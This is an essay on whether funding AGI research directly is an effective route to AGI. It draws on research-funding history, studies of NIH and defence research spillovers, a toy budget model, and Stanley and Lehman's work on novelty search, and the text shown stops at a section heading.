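# Whether directly funding AGI research is an effective way to reach AGI

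## The argument against funding AGI directly

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. Some companies, including OpenAI and DeepMind, explicitly aim to build it. According to an old argument, funding that aim directly mostly does not bring AGI nearer, because the advances that matter come from general techniques that people developed for other purposes, often by accident. On this view, a funder who wants AGI would do better to pay for good computer science and good hardware.

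People who define AGI differently will read the same history in opposite ways. Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google and co-author of a standard AI textbook, sets the bar low. In an interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Peter Norvig Discusses*, he compares current programs to ENIAC, the electronic computer of 1945. ENIAC was clunky, slow and short of memory, but it was completely general, because any machine with a few basic kinds of instruction and a readable, writable memory can in principle compute whatever any other computer can. In a LinkedIn post reproduced in Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig*, he writes that AGI "is not solved, but it has arrived." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He pointed out that models of GPT-4's generation could not competently read a full-length book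 or cross-examine a hostile witness, and that high benchmark scores prove little when outsiders don't know what the model trained on.

If Norvig is right, AGI already exists, and the question about funding is mostly the historical one of who paid for the first large language models and whether they would have appeared anyway. If AGI has to match people at everything, we may not have reached it yet, and a funder wants to know how money could help. Meeting this higher standard would also take more advances, which makes it more likely that at least one will come from a field no AGI funder thought to support.

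### What a funder can pay for

People may mean quite different things by "funding AGI". A funder can pay an organisation that aims to build AGI and let it choose its own methods, as OpenAI's investors do. A funder can also set up a mission-oriented programme, with a practical goal, milestones and usually a deadline. The Apollo moon landings are the famous example, and the US defence department tried something similar for machine intelligence in the 1980s with its Strategic Computing programme. Or a funder can pay for general research and infrastructure, meaning undirected research that scientists choose for its interest, plus the chips, datasets and programming tools that many fields share.

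Direct funding means money given to a project or organisation because its stated aim is AGI or machine intelligence in general. This includes money for any AGI company. It includes money for a mission-oriented programme only if the mission is machine intelligence, so funding a programme to build a driverless car does not count, however much AI the programme produces.

The definition classifies funding by its purpose, but the work it pays for can be very different. Critics of nanotechnology funding complain that money raised for molecule-sized robots ended up paying for ordinary chemistry. Something similar could happen with AGI, and that wouldn't necessarily be bad. A lab that raises money for AGI and spends it on better chips and software is paying for general infrastructure, so comparing direct and general funding by label alone will miscount both.

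### The premises

Written out, the argument against direct funding has three steps:

1. The decisive advances towards AGI came from work with other aims.
2. Nobody could have said beforehand which work would matter.
3. Therefore a dollar spent on AGI directly brings it less close than a dollar spent more broadly.

The "therefore" needs more support. Step 1 is about history, step 2 is about what people could predict, and step 3 is about what the next dollar does. Each could be true while the other two are false, and they need different evidence.

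One could check the historical claim by finding out who paid for each component of a present-day AI system, and why. Graphics processors, the chips that now train most AI models, support the argument because engineers designed them to draw video games. Other cases are harder to classify because a researcher and a funder can have different aims for the same work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that the goal of human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to AI for the field's first sixty years. He also describes how Alan Turing, in 1948, considered a machine that would imitate a whole person, decided that the sensors and motors of the day might not be up to it, and concluded that games and cryptography were the best places to begin. Turing would presumably have seen a chess program as work toward human-level intelligence, but whoever paid for the computer might have had another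 aim. Since the argument is about funding, such cases should be classified by the funder's aim.

Even if step 1 were clearly established, it would prove less than it seems to. Most research money has always gone to things other than AGI, so most advances should come from other research even if AGI projects are excellent value. The more useful measure is advances per dollar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI projects received 1 per cent of research money and produced 5 of every 100 decisive advances. Step 1 would look secure, because 95 per cent of the advances came from work with other aims. But AGI projects would have produced 5 advances for each per cent of the money, compared with 95/99, or about 0.96, for everything else, which makes them roughly five times as productive per dollar. Economists face the same difficulty when they study spillovers, the benefits that research brings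 to a field its funder was not paying for.

The predictive claim rests on serendipity, which is a valuable finding that the researcher or the funder was not looking for. This is different from step 1, though the two are easily confused. The makers of graphics processors had no interest in AGI, but an alert AGI funder could still have noticed early what the chips were good for and bought thousands of them. In that case step 1 holds, step 2 fails, and directing the money works. Step 2 can also hold without step 1, because an AGI lab could stumble on the crucial method while looking for a different one.

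Testing step 2 requires forecasts written down in advance, including those that turned out wrong. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made one in an old blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He expected neuroscientists studying the cortex to be of little use to AGI efforts for at least five years, and guessed that the important developments within ten years would include deep belief networks (an early kind of deep neural network) and temporal graphical models. Deep networks did turn out to matter enormously, though temporal graphical models mattered much less. A funder who had split the money evenly across Legg's list would have wasted a good part of it but still backed the right family of methods, so the word "nobody" in step 2 looks too strong. However, one good guess is weak evidence without a count of the informed people who guessed differently.

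### What the next dollar adds

The marginal claim relies on two ideas, counterfactual effect and marginal return, which a house move can illustrate. Suppose two people need four hours to carry everything up to a new flat, but they pay a third person $50 to help and the job takes three. The counterfactual effect of the $50 is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Here that is one hour, even though the helper carried a third of the boxes. If a friend would otherwise have done the same work for free, the counterfactual effect is zero. The marginal return is what the next $50 adds, as opposed to what the average $50 has achieved. Paying a fourth person might save only ten more minutes, because the stairs are narrow.

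Steps 1 and 2 could both be true and step 3 false. General research might already have so much money that another dollar would do very little. Or the general parts might all exist by now, leaving only the expensive work of scaling them up and fitting them together. (This is roughly the "runway" idea, that a problem has to reach a certain state before concentrated money can speed up progress on it.) Step 3 could also be true without steps 1 and 2. AGI companies might have made every important discovery on purpose and now have so much money that the next dollar would do more almost anywhere else. We can't settle this from history unless returns have stayed the same. Better evidence is what extra money achieves now at AGI labs and in general research.

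"Effective" is ambiguous as well. Funding could make AGI more likely, make it arrive sooner, or make it cheaper to reach in total, and a policy can do well on one of these and badly on another. A funder who waits for computers to get cheaper will spend less but reach AGI later. Running five rival projects at once will probably bring AGI sooner, but it will duplicate a lot of work. For someone who thinks AGI is bound to come eventually, funding can change only the date and the total cost. The phrase "less close" in step 3 is most naturally read as a claim about the date.

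### Early statements for and against

In the early summer of 2007, Norvig introduced a talk at Google by Ben Goertzel, who ran a small AGI company called Novamente and took the opposite side of this argument. *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (Goertzel, 2007) reconstructs the introduction from memory. Google's co-founder Larry Page had supposedly asked whether the company should be doing something about "Strong AI", so Norvig entered human-level intelligence in the planning software for 2030. Within an hour, a colleague had added a Macintosh version, due ninety days later. Norvig, who was in a position to act on the argument for general funding, made it more seriously by saying that he was building useful tools that would speed up future AGI researchers along with everyone else.

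Goertzel wished, for society's sake, that Google would put its money and hardware behind AGI, and he thought the cost would be trivial next to the company's resources. But he doubted that Google would spend the money well. He saw AGI as a deep conceptual problem about cognition, and thought that a company relying on great programmers and masses of data would produce useful narrow products but not AGI. An unnamed colleague of his said that Google had plenty of money and engineers but too few thinkers.

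That September, Norvig spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to an attendee's account, *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), he had searched Google Scholar for AI papers containing the phrase "unlike previous" and found that claims of novelty looked much the same from 1968 onwards. This suggested to him that no major discovery was close. Farber (2007) reported in *Google co-evolving with the Web* that Norvig also said AGI would need probabilistic first-order logic (formal logic that can handle uncertainty), hierarchical representation, and learning over both, continuously and efficiently, with lots of data.

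These old opinions are a small test of step 2. Large language models learn layered representations from enormous amounts of data, much as Norvig's list would suggest, though they are not built around logic, the first item on it. Goertzel's view that programming and data would not be enough has held up less well. A philanthropist in 2007 who gave everything to the person keenest on AGI would have paid for the less productive approach, which counts against direct funding. Still, at least one expert had a good part of the answer. Step 2 would be easier to defend if it claimed only that an outside funder had no way to tell which expert to believe.

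A much blunter position appeared in August 2010 in a comment thread on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, by the pseudonymous XiXiDu (2010), had questioned the case for donating to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One commenter, who had no reference to hand, credited Norvig with the view that there was no point in resuming attempts at AGI until the field had made another couple of decades of progress. This goes well beyond the remarks that Goertzel recorded, in which Norvig doesn't tell anyone to stop. One reply was that it might not be outlandish to think that a given sum spent on AI theory would cut the expected time to AI by more than the same sum spent on AGI projects using existing theory. This is almost the same as step 3, with the benefit measured by how much sooner AI arrives.

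The two sides of the exchange disagreed about what would have to improve first. One side's answer was the theory and tools that come out of work on particular machine-learning problems. The other side's answer included better programming tools and more computing power. It argued that computing power was not really what held researchers back, but that they avoided designs too big for a cheap desktop computer. Given how much computation today's models use, the second side seems to have been right to recommend more computing power but wrong about why it was needed.

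The next year, Norvig (2011) made a related case in *The Machine Age*, a newspaper column, writing that AI had turned out to be "more like cancer research than a moon shot". Apollo reached its goal on schedule and then progress stopped. Cancer proved to be many connected problems, and over twenty years death rates fell by 21 per cent in men and 12 per cent in women, through better screening, less smoking and dozens of specific treatments. This is a good argument against expecting a single breakthrough, but a weaker one against direct funding, because the war on cancer was a declared national effort with a named target. If anything, the comparison suggests that a funder can aim at a distant goal and get steady results by paying for work on the smaller problems within it.

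*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* quotes a remark, apparently by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, that when governments set up a big project to build something, it fails, but "when they fund long-term research it works." Apollo is an obvious counterexample, unless the rule covers only problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, which seems to be what the speaker meant.

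By 2018 some people worried that nobody would fund AGI. That August a conference on human-level AI drew more than 500 people to Prague, and GoodAI's *HLAI Conference* lists a panel there on investing in AGI. Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* reported that the panellists ruled out private funding, because venture capitalists wanted their money back within five to ten years and AGI was too far off. "Investors only fund something when they see the end of the tunnel," said Marian Gazdik of Startup Grind Europe. Jakub Kotowski of MSD, a drug company, thought the wait too long and uncertain even for firms the size of Google and IBM. On this view, governments should fund the research first, and private investors could pick up the most promising results later.

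Many of the conference's attendees were less pessimistic about the date. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported a poll in which 37 per cent of them expected human-level AI within ten years, the limit of the investors' own time horizon, and another 28 per cent expected it to take twenty. People who attend such a conference are hardly a neutral sample, but an investor who believed them had a reason to fund AGI research.

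None of the panellists could say how a government should invest in AGI, though some suggested giving the money to private managers such as themselves. Their argument that public money would make the difference depended on private money not coming, but OpenAI and its rivals went on to raise billions from private investors.

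## How often research pays off outside its target

The panellists in Prague thought investors would avoid AGI because it was too far off. Economists have reason to expect companies to spend too little on research in general, because much of the benefit goes to somebody else.

### Why knowledge spills over

Economists call ideas non-rival because one person's use of an idea, such as a theorem, doesn't leave less of it for others. Ideas are also hard to contain, since they spread through published papers, products that rivals can take apart, and employees who change jobs. In medicine, *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) lists trained graduates, new instruments and new firms among the routes by which public science reaches private companies.

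Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project would cost a company $10 million and earn it $6 million, while companies in other industries would gain another $9 million from the results. The project is worth doing because the total benefit is $15 million, but the company will turn it down. Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that the gap between the total benefit and the company's share is especially wide for basic research, because nobody can say in advance which industry will use the results. A company with many different products has more reason to fund such research, since an unexpected result is more likely to be useful for one of them. Kenneth Arrow added in 1962 that companies can't easily insure against research failing, and that information is hard to sell because buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have it without paying.

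All this supports subsidising research in general, for example through patents or public grants. But someone who only wants AGI benefits only from the spillovers that flow into AGI from other research, and those are free as long as somebody else pays for the work. They need to fund only what nobody else will, which on Nelson's and Arrow's account is most likely to be basic research. The same account implies that companies will underinvest less in AGI than in most research, at least if whoever builds it can sell it to nearly every industry. That may be part of the reason private investors funded AGI research after all.

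### Bush, Kilgore and Polanyi

If companies spend too little on research, governments that add money have to decide whether to direct it at specific goals. Vannevar Bush ran the US government's wartime research agency, which backed radar, early computers and the atomic bomb project. In his 1945 report *Science, The Endless Frontier*, he argued that nobody can neatly plan science or tie it to social goals, because so much progress comes from unexpected sources. He thought the wartime successes were possible only because scientists had built up "a large backlog of scientific data" in many fields before the war (The New Atlantis, 2020).

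The war is an odd example to use in support of undirected research, because Vannevar Bush's wartime agency was highly mission-oriented. His argument makes more sense as a claim about order, in which undirected research builds up knowledge and a concentrated effort then uses it. On that reading, he gives no reason to avoid direct funding once enough knowledge has built up.

His main opponent was Harley Kilgore, a senator from West Virginia. Kilgore wanted research aimed at particular social and economic goals, with politics as well as science guiding where federal money went (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024, *Unexpectedness in medical research*). Congress argued for five years, and the president vetoed one bill, before the National Science Foundation Act passed in 1950 (dates from the National Association of Scholars' *Rescuing Science*).

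The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the best-known theoretical case against steering research in his 1962 essay "The Republic of Science". He imagined a group of people putting together a giant jigsaw puzzle. They do badly if each works alone on a separate copy, or if a boss tells everyone which piece to try next. They do best when each person watches what the others have placed and looks for the next piece that fits. Polanyi thought scientists can work this way because published results let each of them see where their own skills have become useful. He thought no central planner could know enough to make those choices for them.

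Polanyi's puzzle analogy is a good argument against a planner who assigns problems to researchers. It is a weaker argument against a funder who wants one corner of the puzzle finished, because Polanyi's puzzlers might leave that corner until last. It is also a weak argument against funding an AGI organisation that lets its researchers choose their own methods, because the researchers still make most of the local decisions, as Polanyi wanted.

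The same dispute has run for decades at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, among people who all had an interest in the answer. Aslan and colleagues quote the first head of its grants programme, who wrote in 1946 that "the bypaths often lead to more important findings" than the roads they branch from. Fifty years later the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, told Congress much the same thing. Meanwhile, patients' groups lobbied for money for their own diseases, and Congress created institutes for particular diseases, usually over the objections of the agency's leaders.

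The astronomer Abraham Loeb makes a milder proposal in *How to Nurture Scientific Discoveries Despite Their Unpredictable Nature* (2012). He would leave most money with goal-directed projects but give a small share, "say 20%", to research centres with no set goals. He gives no basis for that figure. In one of his examples, from the early 1960s, a NASA expert panel judged a proposed X-ray telescope. The panel expected it to see little except stars like the Sun, and NASA turned it down. The first X-ray astronomy satellite was delayed by a decade, and astronomers now know that the X-ray sky is full of black holes, the remains of exploded stars and clusters of galaxies. The example shows that experts can fail to predict what will matter, but Loeb chose it because they failed, so it doesn't show how often they do.

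### How to split a budget

A small model can show what would have to be true for 20 per cent, or any other share, to be right. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A funder has a fixed budget and cares about one target. They spend x on the target and y on each of n other fields, and progress on the target is

√x + s√y + s√y + … (one s√y for each other field).

The square roots give diminishing returns, so four times the money produces twice the progress. The number s is the strength of the spillover. If s is 0.5, a field's research helps the target half as much as spending the same amount directly on the target would.

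At the best split, the last dollar adds the same amount wherever it goes, since otherwise the funder could do better by moving it. The last dollar on the target adds 1/(2√x), and the last dollar on another field adds s/(2√y). Setting these equal gives √y = s√x, or y = s²x. If s is 0.5, each other field should get a quarter as much as the target. A single other field would then get 20 per cent of the budget, the same as Loeb's figure. Eight other fields would together get twice as much as the target, or about 67 per cent of the budget. With n other fields, their combined share is ns²/(1 + ns²).

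If eight other fields produce useful spillovers, a funder who gave everything to the target would get only about 58 per cent of the progress that the best split would produce. The best split still gives the target a third of the money, four times as much as any other field. The target's share shrinks as more fields are added, but it never reaches zero.

This result is partly due to the square root, which makes the first dollar spent on anything extremely valuable. If returns didn't diminish, the funder should put everything into the target when s is below 1 and nothing into it when s is above 1. So even if spillovers are large, someone who thinks direct funding should be zero still has to argue that other fields do more for the target than direct work does, or that somebody else has already paid for enough direct work.

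The rule gives very different answers in different circumstances, all with s at 0.5:

| Situation | Best share of this funder's budget for the target |
|---|---|
| One other useful field | 80% |
| Eight other useful fields | 33% |
| Eight useful fields, each already holding a quarter of this funder's budget | 100% |
| Eight useful fields with no money, and a target already holding half of this funder's budget | 0% |
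| Eight useful fields hidden among 80 candidates | 83% |
| Eight hidden among 80, and only a one-in-ten chance that direct work helps at all | 5% |

The share of its budget that a funder should give the target depends on what others already spend, and it can be 100% or 0% even when spillovers are equally strong. Suppose the target should get a third of all funding, and the funder has $100 million. If each of the eight other fields already has $25 million and the target has nothing, the total is $300 million, so the funder should give the target the whole $100 million. If the other fields have nothing and the target already has $50 million, the total is $150 million and the target already has its third, so the funder should spend everything on the other fields.

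A funder also has to guess how others will respond. Governments and charities seem to cut back on diseases where someone else is spending. VoxEU gives the example of Brazil, whose government spends less on HIV research than on dengue research although HIV does more harm there, perhaps because the United States already spends so much on HIV. A programme officer at the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a medical charity, said that when the NIH developed its programmes for turning laboratory science into treatments, "we retired ours." A grant has less counterfactual effect if it leads another funder to withdraw. Even so, according to Coefficient Giving's *A quantitative approach to vaccine funding*, research money still varies by ten times or more across infectious diseases in relative terms, often for no good reason, so a funder who looks for neglected targets may find unusually good ones.

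The last two rows of the table bear on step 2 of the argument against direct funding, that nobody could have said beforehand which work would matter. If eight of 80 fields outside the target are useful and the funder can't tell which, a dollar spent on any one of them has only a one-in-ten chance of helping. The funder should then put 83 per cent into the target, compared with 33 per cent when they knew which fields were useful. If money spent on the target also has just a one-in-ten chance of being useful, the target's share falls to 5 per cent. So step 2 is a reason to spread money widely, as people usually take it to be, only if it makes the much stronger claim that a funder knows as little about which AGI research is promising as about which other research is.

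The model also assumes that progress in one field can substitute for progress in another. But AGI may need both good algorithms and fast chips, and either may be of little use without the other. If progress were √x × √y, where x and y are the amounts spent on the two fields, the best split would be half and half, regardless of which field was the target.

### Tracing inventions backwards

One way to measure spillovers is to trace the parts of a finished invention back to their origins. Two US government agencies did this in the 1960s and reached opposite conclusions.

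The Defense Department set up Project Hindsight to find out what it had gained from the roughly $10 billion it spent on science and technology between 1945 and 1963. Teams of its own scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a cargo plane. They looked for science and technology that an earlier system of the same kind had not used, then traced each piece back to when someone had the idea and first tested it. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (1969), lists 710 of these "events". In 61 per cent of them, the people involved were trying to meet the needs of a specific system. Basic research aimed at an assigned problem reached a weapon in about nine years, while some undirected basic research took 20 or more.

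Hindsight also comes unusually close to measuring advances per dollar. The department estimated that industry and other agencies had paid for about 40 per cent of the relevant research, yet the department itself had directly financed more than 85 per cent of the useful contributions. The department, which wanted the weapons, therefore got nearly four times as many useful contributions per dollar as the other funders. This is some evidence for direct funding, although "defence" is a broad aim and the department paid for plenty of general work under that heading. More than 80 per cent of the events were used in more than one weapon system.

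The scientific work that the most weapon systems relied on included information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propellants and transistors. This work is hard to classify as targeted or untargeted, because most of it was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what problems the weapon designers were having.

In at least three cases in the report, including a missile called Lance, managers approved development after hearing, wrongly, that the necessary science and technology already existed. About 41 per cent of the events behind Lance took place after development had begun. The engineers couldn't list in advance what they would need, but they found it while working on the missile. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that unpredictability makes direct funding fail.

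When the department circulated its first results in 1966, academic scientists were furious. The next year, Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reported that officials in other agencies doubted whether Hindsight had any direct bearing on the usefulness of basic research, but were considering using its methods to study basic research themselves. The National Science Foundation replied with *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. It traced the origins of five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), and matrix isolation (a way of trapping molecules in a frozen solid to study them). Researchers sorted the events behind these innovations into research with no mission, research with a mission, and development,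 and concluded that all five originated in research with no mission.

An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) compares TRACES and Hindsight in detail. In TRACES, research with no mission made up about 70 per cent of the events, but the researchers looked back as far as the 1850s, while Hindsight's teams counted nothing before 1945. The TRACES researchers began the history of ferrites with crystal chemistry in 1895, more than fifty years before the first commercial use of ferrites in computers.

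Figures that IEEE Technology and Society Magazine reproduces from TRACES allow a rough estimate of how much this difference matters. In those figures, 70 per cent of the events with no mission had already happened 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. Of every 100 events, 70 had no mission, and a 20-year limit would keep only about 21 of those. If the other 30 followed the mission-oriented pattern, it would keep about 19 of them. The share of research with no mission would fall from 70 per cent to roughly half. That's a big drop, but Hindsight attributed only a handful of its events to basic science, so something else must explain much of the disagreement.

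Hindsight and TRACES may have reached different results for several reasons. The Defense Department studied better versions of things it already had, while the National Science Foundation mostly studied new things, which are probably closer to basic science. The TRACES teams had a lot of freedom in classifying events. Each agency also found that its own kind of funding worked. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit Hindsight before the results were in. Hindsight also has a serious flaw, because it counts every event equally. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, one of its few basic-science events was the creation of the transistor. Few of the other events can have mattered nearly as much. The Hindsight report itself says that people ignorant of quantum physics could hardly have invented the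 transistor just by looking for a smaller amplifier.

The 2019 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine defends Hindsight's 20-year limit. For most of the weapon systems, the number of events fell steadily as the teams looked back more than about five years before development, so a longer search might have added little. The article also predicts, as a thought experiment, that a 50-year search today would give results similar to Hindsight's 20-year search because so much engineering has happened since the war, but nobody has run the longer search.

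Whether Hindsight or TRACES is the better guide to AGI depends partly on how new AGI would be. If it is an improved version of today's language models, it resembles a new missile in an existing line, and Hindsight's results are more relevant. If it requires something as new as the first electron microscope was, TRACES is more relevant, and the crucial work may be decades old or may not look like AI research. Both agencies chose inventions that had succeeded, so neither study shows how much money went into directed or undirected research that produced no successful invention.

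### Following grants forwards

Later researchers reversed the method by starting with grants, including those that failed, and looking at what they produced. Most of this work is about the NIH, which keeps unusually good records.

Comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones would mislead, because officials may send money to fields that were about to advance anyway. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by using a quirk in the NIH's rules. Committees of specialists in one area of science, such as cell signalling, score and rank applications about many diseases. The institute for each disease must then fund its applications in rank order until its money runs out. If the cancer institute can afford one more grant, it will fund an application that ranked eighth among weak applications in one committee over one that ranked ninth among strong applications in another, even if the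 ninth had the better score. Some areas of research therefore get extra money by luck.

The researchers measured this luck among the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cut-off, holding constant the number of applications, their scores and their ranks in committee. Their data covered 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 and patents up to 2012. An extra $10 million for an area of research led to about 2.3 more patents by private companies. They counted every patent on closely related research, whether or not it cited NIH work, so the increase can't come merely from public money replacing private money.

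In separate estimates, which don't add up to the overall figure, they found that $10 million led to 1.20 more patents for the disease it was meant for and 1.89 more for other diseases. So at least half of the benefit went to other diseases. They suggest that this is partly because many diseases involve the same scientific questions. For instance, the cancer institute might fund a study of how cells divide in frog embryos, and the results might help people who study ageing.

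Aslan and colleagues looked at papers instead of patents. Since 2008 the NIH has labelled its grants with standard categories, now nearly 300, for diseases and areas of research. The researchers trained a program on these labels and used it to label the publications that resulted from the grants. The 90,962 grants they covered gave 1.25 million pairs of a grant and a publication. In 70 per cent of the pairs, the publication had at least one category that its grant did not, which the researchers call "unexpected". Merging similar categories, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", lowered the figure to 58 per cent. Allowing for the program's mistakes lowered it by another three or four percentage points.

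This study's findings partly support both Bush and Kilgore. Most publications had at least one unexpected category, but just 13 per cent (11 per cent after the merging) had only unexpected categories, so the large majority were at least partly about what the grant was for.

The word "unexpected" is also too strong, because the program compares labels, and a new label may not have surprised the scientists. Yaqub, Coburn and Moore (2023), in *Knowledge spillovers from HIV research-funding*, checked this for HIV grants. Of 118,493 publications, 62 per cent were spillovers, and 40 per cent were still spillovers after they set aside subjects close to HIV. They then read the grant descriptions for 2,000 pairs of grants and publications. Only a quarter of the nearby spillovers and a third of the distant ones seemed unexpected. At those rates, roughly a fifth of all the publications would be unexpected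 spillovers. Research often helps other fields, but someone who had read the grant could often have predicted how. This counts against step 2, which requires the useful spillovers to be truly unexpected.

The NIH sometimes targets research by calling for applications on a narrow topic, often because Congress or an official wants more work on a particular problem. Aslan and colleagues found that publications from these calls were about three to five percentage points more likely to have an unexpected category than publications from other grants. But research on diseases and on patients spilled over a little less on some of their measures. None of these differences is large, and the study can't show what caused them.

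Patents show a similar pattern. Li, Azoulay and Sampat, in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, followed 365,380 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4 per cent led directly to a patent, but 31 per cent produced a paper that was later cited in a private company's patent. Grants aimed at a disease produced such papers slightly more often than the rest (35 per cent against 30), and grants from narrow calls did about as well as those from open competition. If undirected research were far more useful in the long run, some sign of it ought to appear in 25 years of patents, at least in medicine.

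Scientists don't like changing subject, and these comparisons leave out the cost of persuading them. Kyle Myers studied how scientists respond to the NIH's calls for proposals on narrow topics, which typically offer $2 million to $3 million. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he explains that it takes a lot of money to get a scientist to make even a small change of direction. However, his paper *The Elasticity of Science* finds that the calls may attract more productive scientists, and that this may more than make up for the extra cost. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), also based on biomedicine, suggests that a shift towards targeted funding could make research less influential, and recommends giving the money to people who already work on the topic. An AGI company probably avoids some of the cost of persuading scientists to switch, because it mostly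 hires people who want to work on AI anyway, but a government that tried to turn physicists into AGI researchers would have to pay it.

### What flows into one target

The NIH studies track where a grant's results end up being used. Someone who wants AGI needs to know where the research that contributes to a particular goal comes from, and the two patterns can differ greatly even in the same data.

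For someone who wants progress on one disease, funding that disease directly is still much better than funding another, even though more than half of the patents went to other diseases. Those patents were spread over many diseases. The study covered 17 institutes, and $10 million given to one of them produced 1.20 patents in its own area and 1.89 across the other 16, an average of about 0.12 each. Direct funding therefore produced about ten times as many patents for the target disease as the same money given to another institute.

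In the earlier model, this makes s about 0.1. With 16 other fields, their best combined share is only 13 per cent. This estimate is very rough because it assumes that every institute is equally well funded and that spillovers are spread evenly. Real spillovers bunch together, as the HIV study found. If all 1.89 patents had gone to four neighbouring diseases, s would be about 0.4 and those four fields should get 38 per cent. So a funder has reason to look outside the target, but mainly at a few close neighbours, and only if they can tell which fields those are.

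Every spillover out of one disease is a spillover into another, so the average disease receives as much as it gives, but a particular disease may receive more or less. *Cross-disease spillover from research funding*, by Coburn, Yaqub and colleagues, mapped 337,573 publications from grants on four diseases and found that spillovers varied in direction as well as frequency. AGI could also be far from average. It borrows its chips, mathematics and programming tools from other fields, so it may well take in much more than a typical disease does. In that case, s or the number of useful fields would be larger than the NIH figures imply.

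Outside medicine, the evidence is thin. *People, Places & Things* (2026) maps the research that came out of ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy technology. Materials engineering supplied 56 per cent of the papers cited by the 65 publications from 23 of its programmes, but 52 per cent of the papers that later cited those publications were in physical chemistry. An energy funder who looked only at the later citations would have concluded that energy research and physical chemistry were closely linked, and might have missed that the useful knowledge came from materials engineering.

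There seems to be no similar study of computer science, and medicine may be a poor stand-in for it. Azoulay and colleagues assume that knowledge moves in one direction, from science to technology. They admit this is too simple, and say that even critics of the assumption find it more reasonable in the life sciences than elsewhere. In computing, much of the benefit comes through products. An AI lab that buys graphics processors benefits from decades of work on video games without having to cite a paper or a patent. A study of citations would therefore miss some of the largest spillovers into AI, and would make direct funding look better than it is. On the other hand, chip companies already have customers to pay for their research, so an AGI funder's extra dollar might add very little there.

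Newer tools could help with part of this. *Funding the Frontier* (2025) presents a system that links grants to the papers, patents and clinical trials that build on them, but it too traces knowledge forward from its source. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), a study of economic history, instead measures the spillovers a field receives. It uses a language model to compare the titles of old publications, and counts a title as having received a spillover from another field if it resembles that field's recent work more closely than earlier titles in its own field did. Applying this method to the last twenty years of AI papers could show which fields they borrowed from, though it would still miss the contribution of graphics processors.

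## Why pursuing a distant goal directly can fail

The NIH figures suggest that someone who wants progress on one disease should mostly fund work on that disease. The AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman think advice like this fails when the goal is ambitious enough. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that people who keep measuring how close they are to a distant goal, and do whatever brings them closer, will usually get stuck.

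One argument against pursuing a distant goal directly is that the stepping stones, the intermediate results that make the goal possible, often don't resemble it. The first electronic computers ran on vacuum tubes, but nobody invented the vacuum tube in order to compute. A patron in 1900 who wanted a computer and paid only for work on calculating machines would not have funded the development of vacuum tubes.

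Stanley and Lehman call a goal deceptive when progress on the obvious measure leads away from the route that works. In a Chinese finger trap, for example, pulling your fingers apart tightens the woven tube, and you have to push them together to get free. An ambitious goal may involve many deceptive steps like this. According to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, the more ambitious the goal, the less you can tell from a rising score whether the search is on the right path.

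This is a stronger claim than step 2 of the argument against direct funding, that nobody could have predicted which work would matter. If step 2 were the only problem, choosing the projects that look closest to AGI would be no worse than choosing at random. If the goal is deceptive, choosing those projects could be worse than choosing at random, because most of them could be dead ends.

### How novelty search works

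Stanley and Lehman tested the idea with evolutionary algorithms. These programs keep a population of candidate solutions, breed from the best ones, and make small random changes to the offspring. The best candidates are normally the ones closest to the goal, but in novelty search they are the ones least like anything the program has tried before.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used it to evolve small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. The method goes roughly as follows:

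1. Let each network steer the robot for a fixed time, then describe its behaviour with a few numbers. In the maze, these are the coordinates of the place where the robot ends up.
2. Compare this behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots. The novelty score is the average distance to the k most similar behaviours.
3. Add the behaviour to the archive if its score is above a set threshold.
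4. Breed the next networks from those with the highest scores.
5. Check whether any robot has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

In symbols, the novelty of a behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ is the nearest other behaviour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. In the maze, "dist" is the square of the ordinary distance between two end points.

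Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 3. Robot A stops in a dead end beside the goal, and the three nearest earlier robots stopped 1, 1 and 2 units away. Its score is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. Robot B stops far from the goal in an empty corridor, with its three nearest neighbours 10, 10 and 20 units away, so it scores (100 + 100 + 400)/3 = 200. Goal-driven search would breed from A, while novelty search would breed from B. If B's descendants fill the corridor, their scores will fall, and novelty search will favour robots that stop elsewhere.

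Rewarding novelty leads to more complex behavior because the simple novelties run out. At first, a walking robot scores well for falling over in a new way. Once the population has tried the easy ways to fall, a robot has to stay on its feet to do anything new.

### Mazes and walking robots

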